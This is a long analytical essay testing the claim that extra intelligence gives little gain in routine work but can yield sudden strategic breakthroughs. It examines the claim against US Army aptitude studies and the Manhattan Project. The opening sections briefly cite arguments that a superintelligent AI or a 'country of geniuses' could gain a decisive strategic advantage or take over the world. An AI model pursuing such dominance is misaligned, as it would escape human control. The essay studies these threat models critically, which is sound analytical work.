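# Does extra intelligence produce strategic breakthroughs but little gain in routine work? The historical cases and their limits

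## The claim and the four steps it needs

Some people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that intelligence beyond what a job requires adds little to ordinary work. In science, however, they think it can produce sudden breakthroughs, which can give one country or company a sudden advantage over its rivals. They usually cite the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War as a precedent. If they are right, AI could change daily economic life only modestly and still upset the balance of power.

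A filing clerk illustrates the part about ordinary work. A brilliant clerk files little faster than a competent one, because most of the job consists of walking to cabinets and putting paper in drawers. Suppose that six minutes of every hour go on deciding where a document belongs. A clerk who decided instantly would finish the hour's work in 54 minutes, a gain of about 11 percent, and no further cleverness could add to that. (A clever clerk might also redesign the filing system, which is a different kind of contribution and a complication for the claim.)

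A brilliant physicist, on the other hand, may find what a hundred competent ones miss. Suppose that solving a problem requires an idea that a competent physicist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding in a year, and an exceptional one has a 1 in 5 chance. A hundred competent physicists working independently then have about a 1 percent chance of finding it, against 20 percent for the exceptional one. But these numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on them. If each competent physicist had a 1 in 500 chance, the hundred would have about an 18 percent chance, nearly the same as the exceptional one. Nobody knows such odds in advance, so people who debate this question often end up arguing about history.

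*Ability* means how well a person or machine reasons and solves problems, however people measure it. *Excess intelligence* is ability beyond what someone needs to do a given task adequately, so the same person may have plenty of it for filing but none for a research problem. *Routine work* applies known methods to familiar problems. An *operational gain* is an improvement in how well people carry out existing tasks with existing means, such as the redesigned filing system. A *breakthrough* is a result that known methods did not produce and that makes something new possible. A *strategic leap* is a sudden change in what one side in a contest can do, large enough to alter the likely outcome. Most breakthroughs don't lead to strategic leaps. For example, the gene-editing technique CRISPR transformed biology but didn't give any country a victory over another.

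The *marginal returns to intelligence* are how much more people achieve when ability rises a little and everything else stays fixed. If output *Q* depends on ability *a* and on other inputs *x* (labour, materials, data, time), the marginal return is the slope ∂*Q*/∂*a* at constant *x*. The claim is that this slope falls towards zero in routine work but stays well above zero for breakthroughs. When the slope is near zero, the cause is often a *bottleneck*, an input whose shortage limits output however much the other inputs increase.

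### Who argues for it

Economists talk about the marginal returns to labour, land and capital. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests adding intelligence to the list in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could do for human welfare if things go well. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more does little good once the planes run out. He thinks people should get used to asking how much being smarter helps with any given task, and how soon.

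The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it would neither transform the world within days nor add very little. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can choose between with data from their accelerators. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physics limits what is possible. Over time, he expects intelligence to get around some of these obstacles, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

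Amodei thinks intelligence has high returns in discovery. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which looks to him like skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects that few people thought promising, and he thinks many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. The 25-year delay with CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers may have lacked some intermediate fact or instrument. He says he is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, because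 an economy involves so many human constraints.

That essay is mostly about medicine and prosperity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei uses the same image to describe a security problem. He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

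The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Our fate might likewise depend on a machine much cleverer than us. Bostrom calls the dangerous position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's guide to the book's chapter on the subject, explains how he thinks it could arise. It depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In some past technological races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size becomes decisive if the leader's machine gets from roughly human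 ability to something far greater before the runner-up's can.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who invests in AI, gave the argument a more military form in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers doing decades of weapons research in a few years. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the American-led coalition's technical lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks the advantage would probably hold even against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

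The Gulf War is good evidence of what better equipment does for an army that already has it. The coalition arrived with its weapons built and its crews trained, so the war can't show how fast a laboratory result becomes a weapon in the field. For that step, Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories, which is an assumption about manufacturing. His mixed record as a forecaster is relevant here. Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), found his predictions with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

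None of the three makes the whole claim. Amodei comes closest, but he distinguishes inventing technology from running an economy, and in the long run he expects AI to become good and cheap enough to do nearly all work. Aschenbrenner predicts economic growth that could reach tens of percent a year once robots supply the labour, which is the opposite of a small gain in routine work. Readers assemble the contrast between small routine gains and sudden breakthroughs from several such arguments, so no single one should be cited as support for it.

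Others doubt the claim. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion (2026), quotes the AI researcher François Chollet and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suspect that human thinking is already close to the achievable limit in many areas. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda (2026) argues that intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear, and that people exhaust its benefits on those problems first.

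### The four steps

Taken as a whole, the claim comes to four statements, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. Output in routine work levels off as ability rises.
2. The output of breakthroughs does not level off over the same range.
3. The necessary talent is rare, and one organisation has gathered it in one place.
4. A breakthrough turns quickly into a strategic advantage.

The easiest step to check is that gains from extra intelligence level off in routine work, because armies and employers test people and then watch them work. US Army aptitude scores give the most direct evidence. Wartime operational research, in which scientists studied how the armed forces used weapons they already had, may be a counterexample. If very able outsiders found large operational gains there, intelligence could improve everyday work more than the filing clerk example suggests. Someone worried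 only about strategic danger could drop this step. It is included because the claim contrasts strategic work with routine work, and because, if the step holds, a lack of change in economic statistics would be weak evidence of safety.

Breakthroughs may depend on the state of a field as much as on the people in it. Mukunda quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who recalled in 1975 that in the early days of quantum mechanics a second-rate physicist could easily do first-rate work, whereas by 1975 a first-rate physicist found it hard to do even second-rate work. If Dirac was right, the same ability produced very different amounts of discovery within one working lifetime. Computer chips provide a long record of how much research it takes to sustain progress. The bomb project and the breaking of Enigma, the German military cipher machine, allow a comparison between what a few exceptional people contributed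 and what the thousands around them did. AI's own results up to late 2026 are evidence about both routine work and discovery, since the same systems do both.

The third step concerns *concentrated talent*, which means many of the ablest people in a field working on one problem in one organisation. Rarity also matters, because rivals with equally able people should get the same result at about the same time. The bomb is a test of this, since other countries tried to repeat it. So is Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, which moved talent for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. With AI, talent can be concentrated without being rare. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and Smith regards this ability to multiply as the most obvious advantage machines have over people. But a rival who obtains the same model has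 the same talent. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or the trained model, unless American laboratories improved their security.

In a dissent written for Grace's guide, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes the last step. He points out that new technologies usually spread because the inventor earns more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them. A small group that does keep its invention still has to out-research everyone else. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. He allows that war is different, since selling to an enemy has obvious drawbacks, but even then he expects allies to share. Researchers at OpenAI add, in a paper on AI and international security, that general-purpose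 technology and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough to dominate today's. The German V-2 rocket and the AI hacking tools of 2026 are both tests of how much military advantage comes from being first with a technology, and the atomic bomb is a test of how long such an advantage lasts.

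### Why historical cases are weak evidence

There are few cases, and most of those above come from a single war. Governments in that war spent freely and were under pressure to win, so money and urgency could explain much of what looks like the effect of talent.

A worse problem is that people remember projects because they succeeded. To learn whether gathering brilliant people produces breakthroughs, we would need to know what share of such gatherings produced one. A list of famous breakthroughs shows only how many of them had brilliant people behind them. If all ten breakthroughs on a list did, there could have been ten brilliant teams that all succeeded, or a thousand of which 990 failed. Amodei's examples from biology, such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, have this problem because they all worked.

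Mukunda describes a case that such lists leave out. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, attempted powered flight with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and flew. They may well have been the abler engineers, whatever their credentials, so the case doesn't show that ability was unimportant. But we are inclined to think they were abler because they succeeded, and ability inferred from their success can't be used to explain it.

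Historical cases also can't show what would have happened otherwise. In the comments under Grace's guide, one reader proposed that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by using its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that nobody can falsify an alternative history. The same readers agreed that Cortés and Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each, but disagreed about why they succeeded. Some credited superior technology and methods, while others credited disease and the many local people who joined the Spanish side.

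These faults affect some cases less than others. Aptitude scores cover soldiers who did badly as well as those who did well, and the German dismissals affected some university departments but not others, which allows at least a rough comparison. These cases deserve more weight than a single famous success. But they still compare humans with one another, and the gap that worries Bostrom is more like the one between humans and gorillas.

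## Army aptitude scores: what more ability buys in routine work

The US armed forces give everyone who enlists the same written test and then assign many of them to work on identical equipment. This allows a fairly direct check of the claim's first step, that the benefit of extra intelligence levels off in routine work.

The services have used the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) since 1950 to decide who may join. The modern version combines four tests from a battery of ten, according to the National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994). A score is a percentile, so someone who scores 57 did better than about 57 percent of young Americans. The services sort these scores into categories, which Winkler, Fernandez and Polich list in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (1992). Category I runs from the 93rd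 to the 99th percentile, II from the 65th to the 92nd, IIIA from the 50th to the 64th, IIIB from the 31st to the 49th, and IV from the 10th to the 30th. The law bars anyone who scores lower from enlisting.

The test measures how well people reason at about age 20, which depends partly on their schooling. Some military researchers call it a test of innate ability, which is too strong. In a sample of recruits from 1967, 92 percent of the low scorers had no schooling beyond the twelfth grade, compared with 13 percent of the high scorers.

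### Missile crews, signal teams and tanks

Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, studied soldiers who operated the Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft. They tested 315 soldiers in simulated air battles, 218 from serving units and the rest fresh from training. Jennifer Kavanagh reports the main results in a 2005 review for RAND, the research institute that carried out the study. Out of 78 hostile aircraft, category IV operators shot down 42 and category I operators 53, about a quarter more. Category I operators also allowed 10 of a possible 28 hits on the places they were defending, compared with 14 for category IV, and used 20 missiles for every ten correct kills, compared with 24. Moving up one category helped at least as much as an extra year of experience.

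From category IV to category I, the numbers of aircraft shot down are 42, 45, 48, 51 and 53. Orvis and colleagues fitted a straight line to the soldiers' scores, and a straight line can't level off, so the nearly even steps between these numbers are poor evidence that the gains from ability stay constant. The study is still good evidence that ability helped.

Winkler and colleagues tested soldiers who set up the radio links between headquarters. They formed teams of three with varying mixes of scores and gave each team a fixed time to get a simulated network working. They tested 240 teams of new graduates from the Army's signal school and 84 teams from serving battalions. Their model predicts a 0.29 chance of success for a serving team whose average score was in the middle of category IV, and 0.89 for one in category I. New graduates did worse at every level, rising from 0.13 to 0.76. These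 four figures are extrapolations from a fitted curve, because few teams had averages at either extreme. The estimates are more reliable in the middle of the range, where the chance for serving teams rose from 0.47 in category IIIB to 0.63 in category IIIA, a gain of 16 percentage points.

The gain for individuals was smaller. When Winkler and colleagues looked at single operators preparing their equipment, moving up one category added only 5 to 8 points to the chance of doing a task correctly. Teamwork may explain part of the difference. If three operators must all succeed and each has a 0.79 chance, the team's chance is 0.79³, or 0.49. If each operator improves to 0.85, the team's chance rises to 0.61, a gain of twelve points from a six-point gain per person. Ability may therefore matter more in routine work that depends on several people than it appears to in tests of individuals.

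The results for tank gunnery are more mixed. Barry Scribner and three colleagues analysed 1,131 crew scores from a firing course that the US Army ran in Germany in the first half of 1984, controlling for the type of tank and the crew's schooling, race and time in service. According to RAND's review, a tank commander at the 60th percentile rather than the 20th raised the crew's score by 20 percent, and the same change in the gunner raised it by 34 percent. The published coefficients imply smaller gains of about 18 and 25 percent. In the model, the score rises with the commander's percentile to the power 0.149 and the gunner's to the power 0.205, and moving from the 20th to the 60th triples the percentile. A formula of this kind assumes diminishing returns, whereas a linear one rules them out.

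Most of that gain seems to have come from the older M-60 tank. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek (2019), in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, report that high scorers shot much better than low scorers in the M-60, but the two groups did almost equally well in the newer M-1. They think the M-1 was easier to operate, which helped the low scorers most. If so, the M-1's designers had already done much of the thinking that M-60 crews had to do themselves.

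Horowitz and colleagues are cautious about this because the Army doesn't assign soldiers to tanks at random. A low scorer in a tank crew may well have other, unmeasured strengths, such as steadiness or good eyesight. In a tank where those strengths matter more, low scorers could match high scorers even though intelligence still helps. Gunnery is also only part of fighting in a tank.

### One curve for easy and hard tasks

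Winkler and colleagues also tested how well 187 teams of new graduates could find faults in a network. Each team had three ten-minute trials with two faults in each, for a maximum of six. This is routine work, since the operators had trained for it, but finding most of the faults was hard. The table compares teams whose average scores were in the middle of category IV with teams whose average scores were in the middle of category I.

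| Faults found | Chance, category IV | Chance, category I | Ratio of chances | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 21 |
| Two or more | 0.25 | 0.87 (corrected) | 3.5 | 20 |
| Three or more | 0.09 | 0.66 | 7 | 20 |
| Four or more | 0.02 | 0.29 | 14 | 20 |

A category I team was about 1.6 times as likely as a category IV team to find at least one fault, but about 14 times as likely to find four or more. A single smooth relation between ability and performance produces both ratios. People who contrast routine work with breakthroughs tend to infer from differences like this that easy and hard tasks follow different laws, with ability adding little on easy tasks and nearly everything on hard ones.

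To see why, it helps to use odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 0.61 is odds of 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6. A chance of 0.97 is odds of about 32. In every row, going from category IV to category I multiplies the odds by about 20. If the odds rise by a factor *k*, a chance *p* becomes *kp*/(1 − *p* + *kp*), so the new chance divided by the old one is

*k* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

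This ratio is close to *k* when *p* is close to zero. It falls toward 1 as *p* approaches 1, because a team that nearly always succeeds has little room to improve. With *k* = 20, the ratio is about 14 for a starting chance of 0.02 and 1.6 for a starting chance of 0.61.

The odds ratio is the same in every row because the researchers used ordered logistic regression, which assumes a single ratio for all levels of difficulty. We therefore can't use the table to test whether the true ratio is constant. It does show that a single relation can produce a large advantage on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks, so explaining that pattern doesn't require a separate law for breakthroughs.

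RAND's review gives category I teams a 0.97 chance of finding two or more faults, the same as their chance of finding one or more, which would mean they never find just one. The figure for two or more is almost certainly a misprint. Under the same assumption, multiplying category IV's odds by 20 gives 0.87, which differs from the printed figure by one digit.

Ratios can also make ability look more useful than it is. Category I teams gained the most percentage points on the task of medium difficulty. They gained 62 points on finding two or more faults, compared with 36 on finding at least one and 27 on finding four or more. The gain in points matters more to an officer who needs a radio link repaired today, while the ratio matters more to someone who can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed, as in some kinds of research.

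Even on a very hard task, this curve implies that a very able team could be replaced by about 20 category IV teams working independently, because a category I team's chance of success is never more than about 20 times a category IV team's. The imaginary physicist who had a 1 in 5 chance of finding an idea, when competent colleagues had 1 in 10,000, had odds about 2,500 times theirs. A gap that large would require either that physicists differ far more than these soldiers did, or that the relation becomes much steeper at the top. The very unequal output of scientists is a reason to suspect something of the kind, but data on signal operators can't show whether it is true.

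### Where extra ability stopped helping

The clearest sign of levelling off comes from an older experiment at Fort Ord, California. In *Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges*, Fox, Taylor and Caylor (1969) studied 183 new recruits from three widely separated aptitude groups: 81 from roughly the bottom of the permitted range (percentiles 10 to 21), 30 from the middle (45 to 55) and 72 from the top (90 to 99). They taught each man individually, using simple language and plenty of pictures, to give the slowest the best chance. Most men did only some of the eight tasks, which ranged from pressing a lever when a light came on to plotting the position of enemy aircraft.

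Low scorers needed two to four times as much training time as high scorers and two to six times as much prompting, depending on the task. On some tasks the groups differed only in how fast they learned, but on others the low scorers also ended at a lower level. Middle scorers usually performed much more like high scorers than low scorers.

The Army's own marks for basic training show the same pattern. Of the low scorers, 33 percent finished above the median for the whole sample, compared with 62 percent of the middle group and 66 percent of the high scorers. Most of the gain came between low and middling ability, with very little beyond that. These are simple counts, so their pattern doesn't depend on a fitted curve, as it does in the Patriot figures.

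The results for separate subjects were less uniform. In rifle marksmanship, 37, 52 and 46 percent of the low, middle and high groups scored above the median, so the most intelligent recruits did slightly worse than the middle group. In the written test on military justice and the code of conduct, the shares were 15, 54 and 85 percent, with no levelling off. The overall result also calls for caution, because the middle group had fewer than 30 men. In addition, the Army aimed its training at slow learners and wanted nearly everyone to pass, so many of the tests left able recruits little room to score higher.

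Many low scorers were in the Army at the time only because the Defense Department had lowered its standards. The department cut the minimum AFQT score from 31 to 10 under a programme described in Bateman's dissertation, *Project 100,000*. About 346,000 men entered under the lower standards between October 1966 and December 1971, nearly two-thirds of them in the Army. Commanders weren't told which men had entered this way, and these men had to meet the same performance standards as everyone else.

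The political scientist Kelly Greenhill summarises the poor results in *Don't Dumb Down the Army*, a 2006 New York Times article. The services reassigned these men at up to 11 times the rate of their peers. Between 9 and 22 percent needed remedial training, compared with 1 to 3 percent of higher scorers in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Those who joined the Marines in 1968 were two and a half times as likely to die in combat as higher-scoring Marines. The death rate is weak evidence of how well they fought, because technical schools had kept their entry standards and the military sent a large share of the men who didn't qualify to the infantry.

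Project 100,000 was a very large trial, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, and it studied the wrong group for testing the claim. The claim is about people with more ability than their job requires, while men who need remedial training have too little for the job as the Army taught it. Defenders of the claim could accept everything in Greenhill's article and still expect a soldier at the 95th percentile to do routine work little better than one at the 60th.

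Experience may also make up for lower ability. Horowitz and colleagues cite data from mock battles at the Army's National Training Center, where higher scores predicted better performance among inexperienced soldiers but not among those with at least 20 months of service. Perhaps the low scorers had caught up, or perhaps the weakest had left and those who stayed had other qualities that made up for their scores.

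Air Force tests of practical skill also show larger differences by experience than by ability. In four specialties listed in RAND's review, people in the top half of the AFQT range outscored those in the bottom half by between 1.5 and 5 points on average, on tests where the typical spread between individuals was about 10. In one of these specialties, high AFQT scorers in their first year averaged 41 points and those in their third year averaged 53, a far larger gap than the one between ability groups. This is hard to reconcile with the Patriot study, in which a difference of one AFQT category matched at least a year of experience. A likely reason is that the Patriot operators had to make quick decisions in unfamiliar battles, while maintenance crews repeat many of the same procedures. Nobody assigned experience at random in either study.

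### Simple and complex jobs

Civilian jobs allow a comparison across a wider range of difficulty. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) collected figures on how much workers in the same job differ in output. They grouped jobs by complexity, meaning how much information a worker has to process. The standard deviation of output, which is roughly the gap between an average worker and one who does better than 84 percent of colleagues, was about 19 percent of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 percent in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs had an even larger spread.

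These figures cover differences in output from every cause, including effort, health and experience. To estimate how much comes from ability, we also need the correlation between ability tests and job performance. Psychologists long put it at about 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that this was too high and estimated it at about 0.31.

Their disagreement is about a statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people with good scores, so the workers in a study differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes the correlation between scores and job performance look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers adjusted for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that they had often assumed far more selection than there was. Hunter and colleagues made a similar correction to their output figures, so those may be somewhat high too.

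Multiplying the spread in output by the correlation roughly estimates the value of ability. With the older correlation of 0.51, a worker one standard deviation above average in ability produces about 10 percent more than average in a simple job, 16 percent more in a medium one and 24 percent more in a complex one. With a correlation of 0.31, the gains are about 6, 10 and 15 percent. These estimates assume that the correlation is the same in every kind of job and that the performance ratings behind it track actual output. Neither assumption is quite right. With either correlation, the estimates show some gain in simple jobs and more than twice that gain in complex ones.

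The first step of the claim is therefore too strong. More ability does raise output in routine work, and how much depends on how hard the work is for the person doing it. The filing clerk fairly represents jobs that almost everyone can do well, but repairing a radio network under time pressure is also routine, and a very able team does much better at it than an average one. All of these people were following procedures that someone else had designed, so the figures don't include what an able person could gain by redesigning the procedures.

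The scores also stop at the top of the ordinary human range. The AFQT goes no higher than 99, so the best test-taker in a hundred and the best in a million get the same score. A percentile is only a rank, so we can't extend the scale to a 150th percentile to predict how a much more capable machine would perform. But the tasks themselves set some limits on improvement. Category I teams already find at least one fault 97 percent of the time, so more intelligence could raise that rate by at most about 3 percent. They find four or more faults only 29 percent of the time, which leaves room for more than a threefold improvement.

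## The atomic bomb: what the scientists added and how easily others repeated it

Aptitude scores can't show what exceptional people achieve when they have no written procedure to follow. The usual example of such work is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It brought together many of the world's best physicists and, within three years of the army taking charge, produced a weapon no other country had. But it also employed roughly 130,000 people, and at most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

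### From fission to the first test

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. Just before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium broke into two roughly equal pieces when they bombarded it with neutrons. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that this released an enormous amount of energy. Each splitting nucleus also released neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States in January 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Gosling, 2010).

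Few physicists expected a bomb to follow. The most promising material was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. One of the machines available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate a gram of it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The US government's first grant for the work, in February 1940, was $6,000.

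In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then both in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum on how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Others had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few pounds of uranium-235 might be enough. Their estimate was too low, but it correctly implied that an aircraft could carry a bomb. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the idea. In July 1941 the committee concluded that Britain could have a bomb in about two years.

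President Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush that October to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. In 1942 the US Army took over and began building factories. Those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, and those at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element that can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

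The laboratory first planned to use the same simple "gun" design for both uranium and plutonium. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that it wouldn't work with plutonium, and on 17 July the project abandoned the plutonium gun. The only alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the plutonium, and at the time it seemed unlikely to work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it that month. On 16 July 1945, his staff successfully tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

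### What exceptional ability contributed

The memorandum is the best evidence that a very small number of people made a large difference. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the American research for Bush. Its chairman, Arthur Compton, and one of its members, Ernest Lawrence, had both won the Nobel Prize in physics. The committee unanimously advised that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and its analysis of the bomb could not have led to a practical weapon. A second panel reported on 11 July that it could promise no immediate applications. Bush received a draft of the British findings a few days later. By November Compton had led another review, which broadly agreed with the British.

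So a calculation that filled a few pages changed the policy of two governments. It's harder to credit superior ability for this. Compton and Lawrence were hardly less able than Frisch and Peierls, but they hadn't asked the same question. Frisch and Peierls had time to ask it partly because the British barred them, as recent refugees, from secret radar research.

Great physicists had also missed a good deal before then. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of atomic power "moonshine". Albert Einstein and Bohr were nearly as doubtful. In 1934 Fermi split uranium in his laboratory without realising it, and fission wasn't discovered for another four years. Amodei might argue from this that more intelligence would have led to the discovery sooner, but these discoveries may also have depended on who happened to look where.

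The crisis of 1944 called for new physics and mathematics at short notice, so the laboratory's talent is easier to see there. The Department of Energy's online history of the project credits the mathematician John von Neumann with a crucial suggestion. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been studying implosion in relative obscurity and with little success when von Neumann visited late in 1943 and argued that a much faster implosion would work better and need less material. Oppenheimer then put the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of perfecting it. When the plutonium gun failed in the summer of 1944, the laboratory was therefore already developing a serious alternative. Few people could have made von Neumann's suggestion, though Neddermeyer was already working on implosion before the visit.

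We can estimate how much solving the crisis mattered from a new timetable that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, drew up on 7 August 1944. He was fairly sure of having one uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. The implosion bombs were less certain. The Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun, and the project trusted the design enough to use it without a full test. If implosion had failed, the United States would probably still have attacked Hiroshima in August 1945, but it would have had only one or two more bombs that year, and the Hanford plants would have contributed nothing to the war.

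### Where the money went

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, breaks down the spending by site through the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
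| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and 4 percent on Los Alamos. Adding the separate research budget and the laboratory at Oak Ridge brings research to only about 9 percent. Bohr reportedly told a colleague he had always said the bomb "couldn't be done without turning the whole country into a factory".

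Oppenheimer agreed that industry was important. He told Congress in 1945 that he deplored his colleagues' tendency to pretend they had done the job with their own hands. Without scientists there would have been no bomb, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". He also played down how new the science was. In testimony reported by Time, he described the wartime work as "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". In a later essay quoted by Time, he wrote that the decisive physics had come straight out of existing laboratories and journals.

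Wellerstein thinks secrecy helps explain why people remember the project as a triumph of physics. Physicists in many countries already understood chain reactions and the basic ideas behind reactors and uranium enrichment, so the government could safely publish them. Its official account left out the difficult chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, so the public read mostly about the physics.

Los Alamos's 4 percent share of the cost doesn't measure its contribution, because the bomb required both the laboratory and the factories. The marginal return to ability depends on how much sooner the bomb would have arrived if the physicists had been slightly more able. After mid-1944, more able physicists probably wouldn't have sped up the uranium bomb much, because its date depended mainly on how fast Oak Ridge could produce uranium-235. For the plutonium bomb, more able people might have saved months.

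Some of the work outside Los Alamos was not routine either, because nobody had ever built plants like these. In early 1942 the project gave one method of separating uranium a lower priority because the barrier it needed seemed so difficult to make. Engineers later solved the problem, and the resulting plant, K-25, became the most expensive in the project. Some of the money in the table therefore paid for engineering breakthroughs.

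Because the country was rich, the government could also make up for some lack of foresight by spending more. In 1942 it funded several ways of producing bomb material at once, since any of them might fail. As an invented example, suppose there were four methods, each with an independent 40 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. A genius who could tell in advance which methods would work would have saved a great deal of money but not raised the chance of success, because in the other 13 percent of cases none of the four works.

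### Why Germany didn't build one

Germany had a head start. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission there, and by the spring of 1940 much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, although the Nazis had driven many other physicists abroad. Yet Gosling concludes that the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

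Historians disagree about why Germany did not build a bomb. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, emphasises the army's decision in early 1942 to leave the research at laboratory scale because it judged that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war. Paul Lawrence Rose, in a book on Heisenberg, argues that Heisenberg misunderstood how a bomb would work and thought it would need tons of uranium. The journalist Thomas Powers has suggested that Heisenberg held the project back on purpose, but most historians reject this.

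Rose's best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. After they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg's first attempt to explain the bomb implied that it contained about a ton of uranium-235. But a German army report of February 1942 had given an estimate of the material needed that was close to the American one of a few months earlier, so someone in Germany had roughly the right figure, whether or not Heisenberg did.

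Wellerstein thinks the argument about Heisenberg matters much less than the lack of factories. German scientists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not far off. Germany never attempted industrial production. The Allies were bombing the country, which was also short of labour and materials, so it's doubtful that a better physicist could have changed the outcome. He might have changed the 1942 decision, as Frisch and Peierls had changed policy in Britain, but the German government would still have had to pay for an industrial complex like Oak Ridge.

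### How large a jump was it?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, has tried to measure sudden progress of this kind. It calls a jump well above the previous trend a *discontinuity* and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 points a year. If it now scores 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity. The group calls a discontinuity *large* if it is at least 100 years and *robust* if a researcher judges it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

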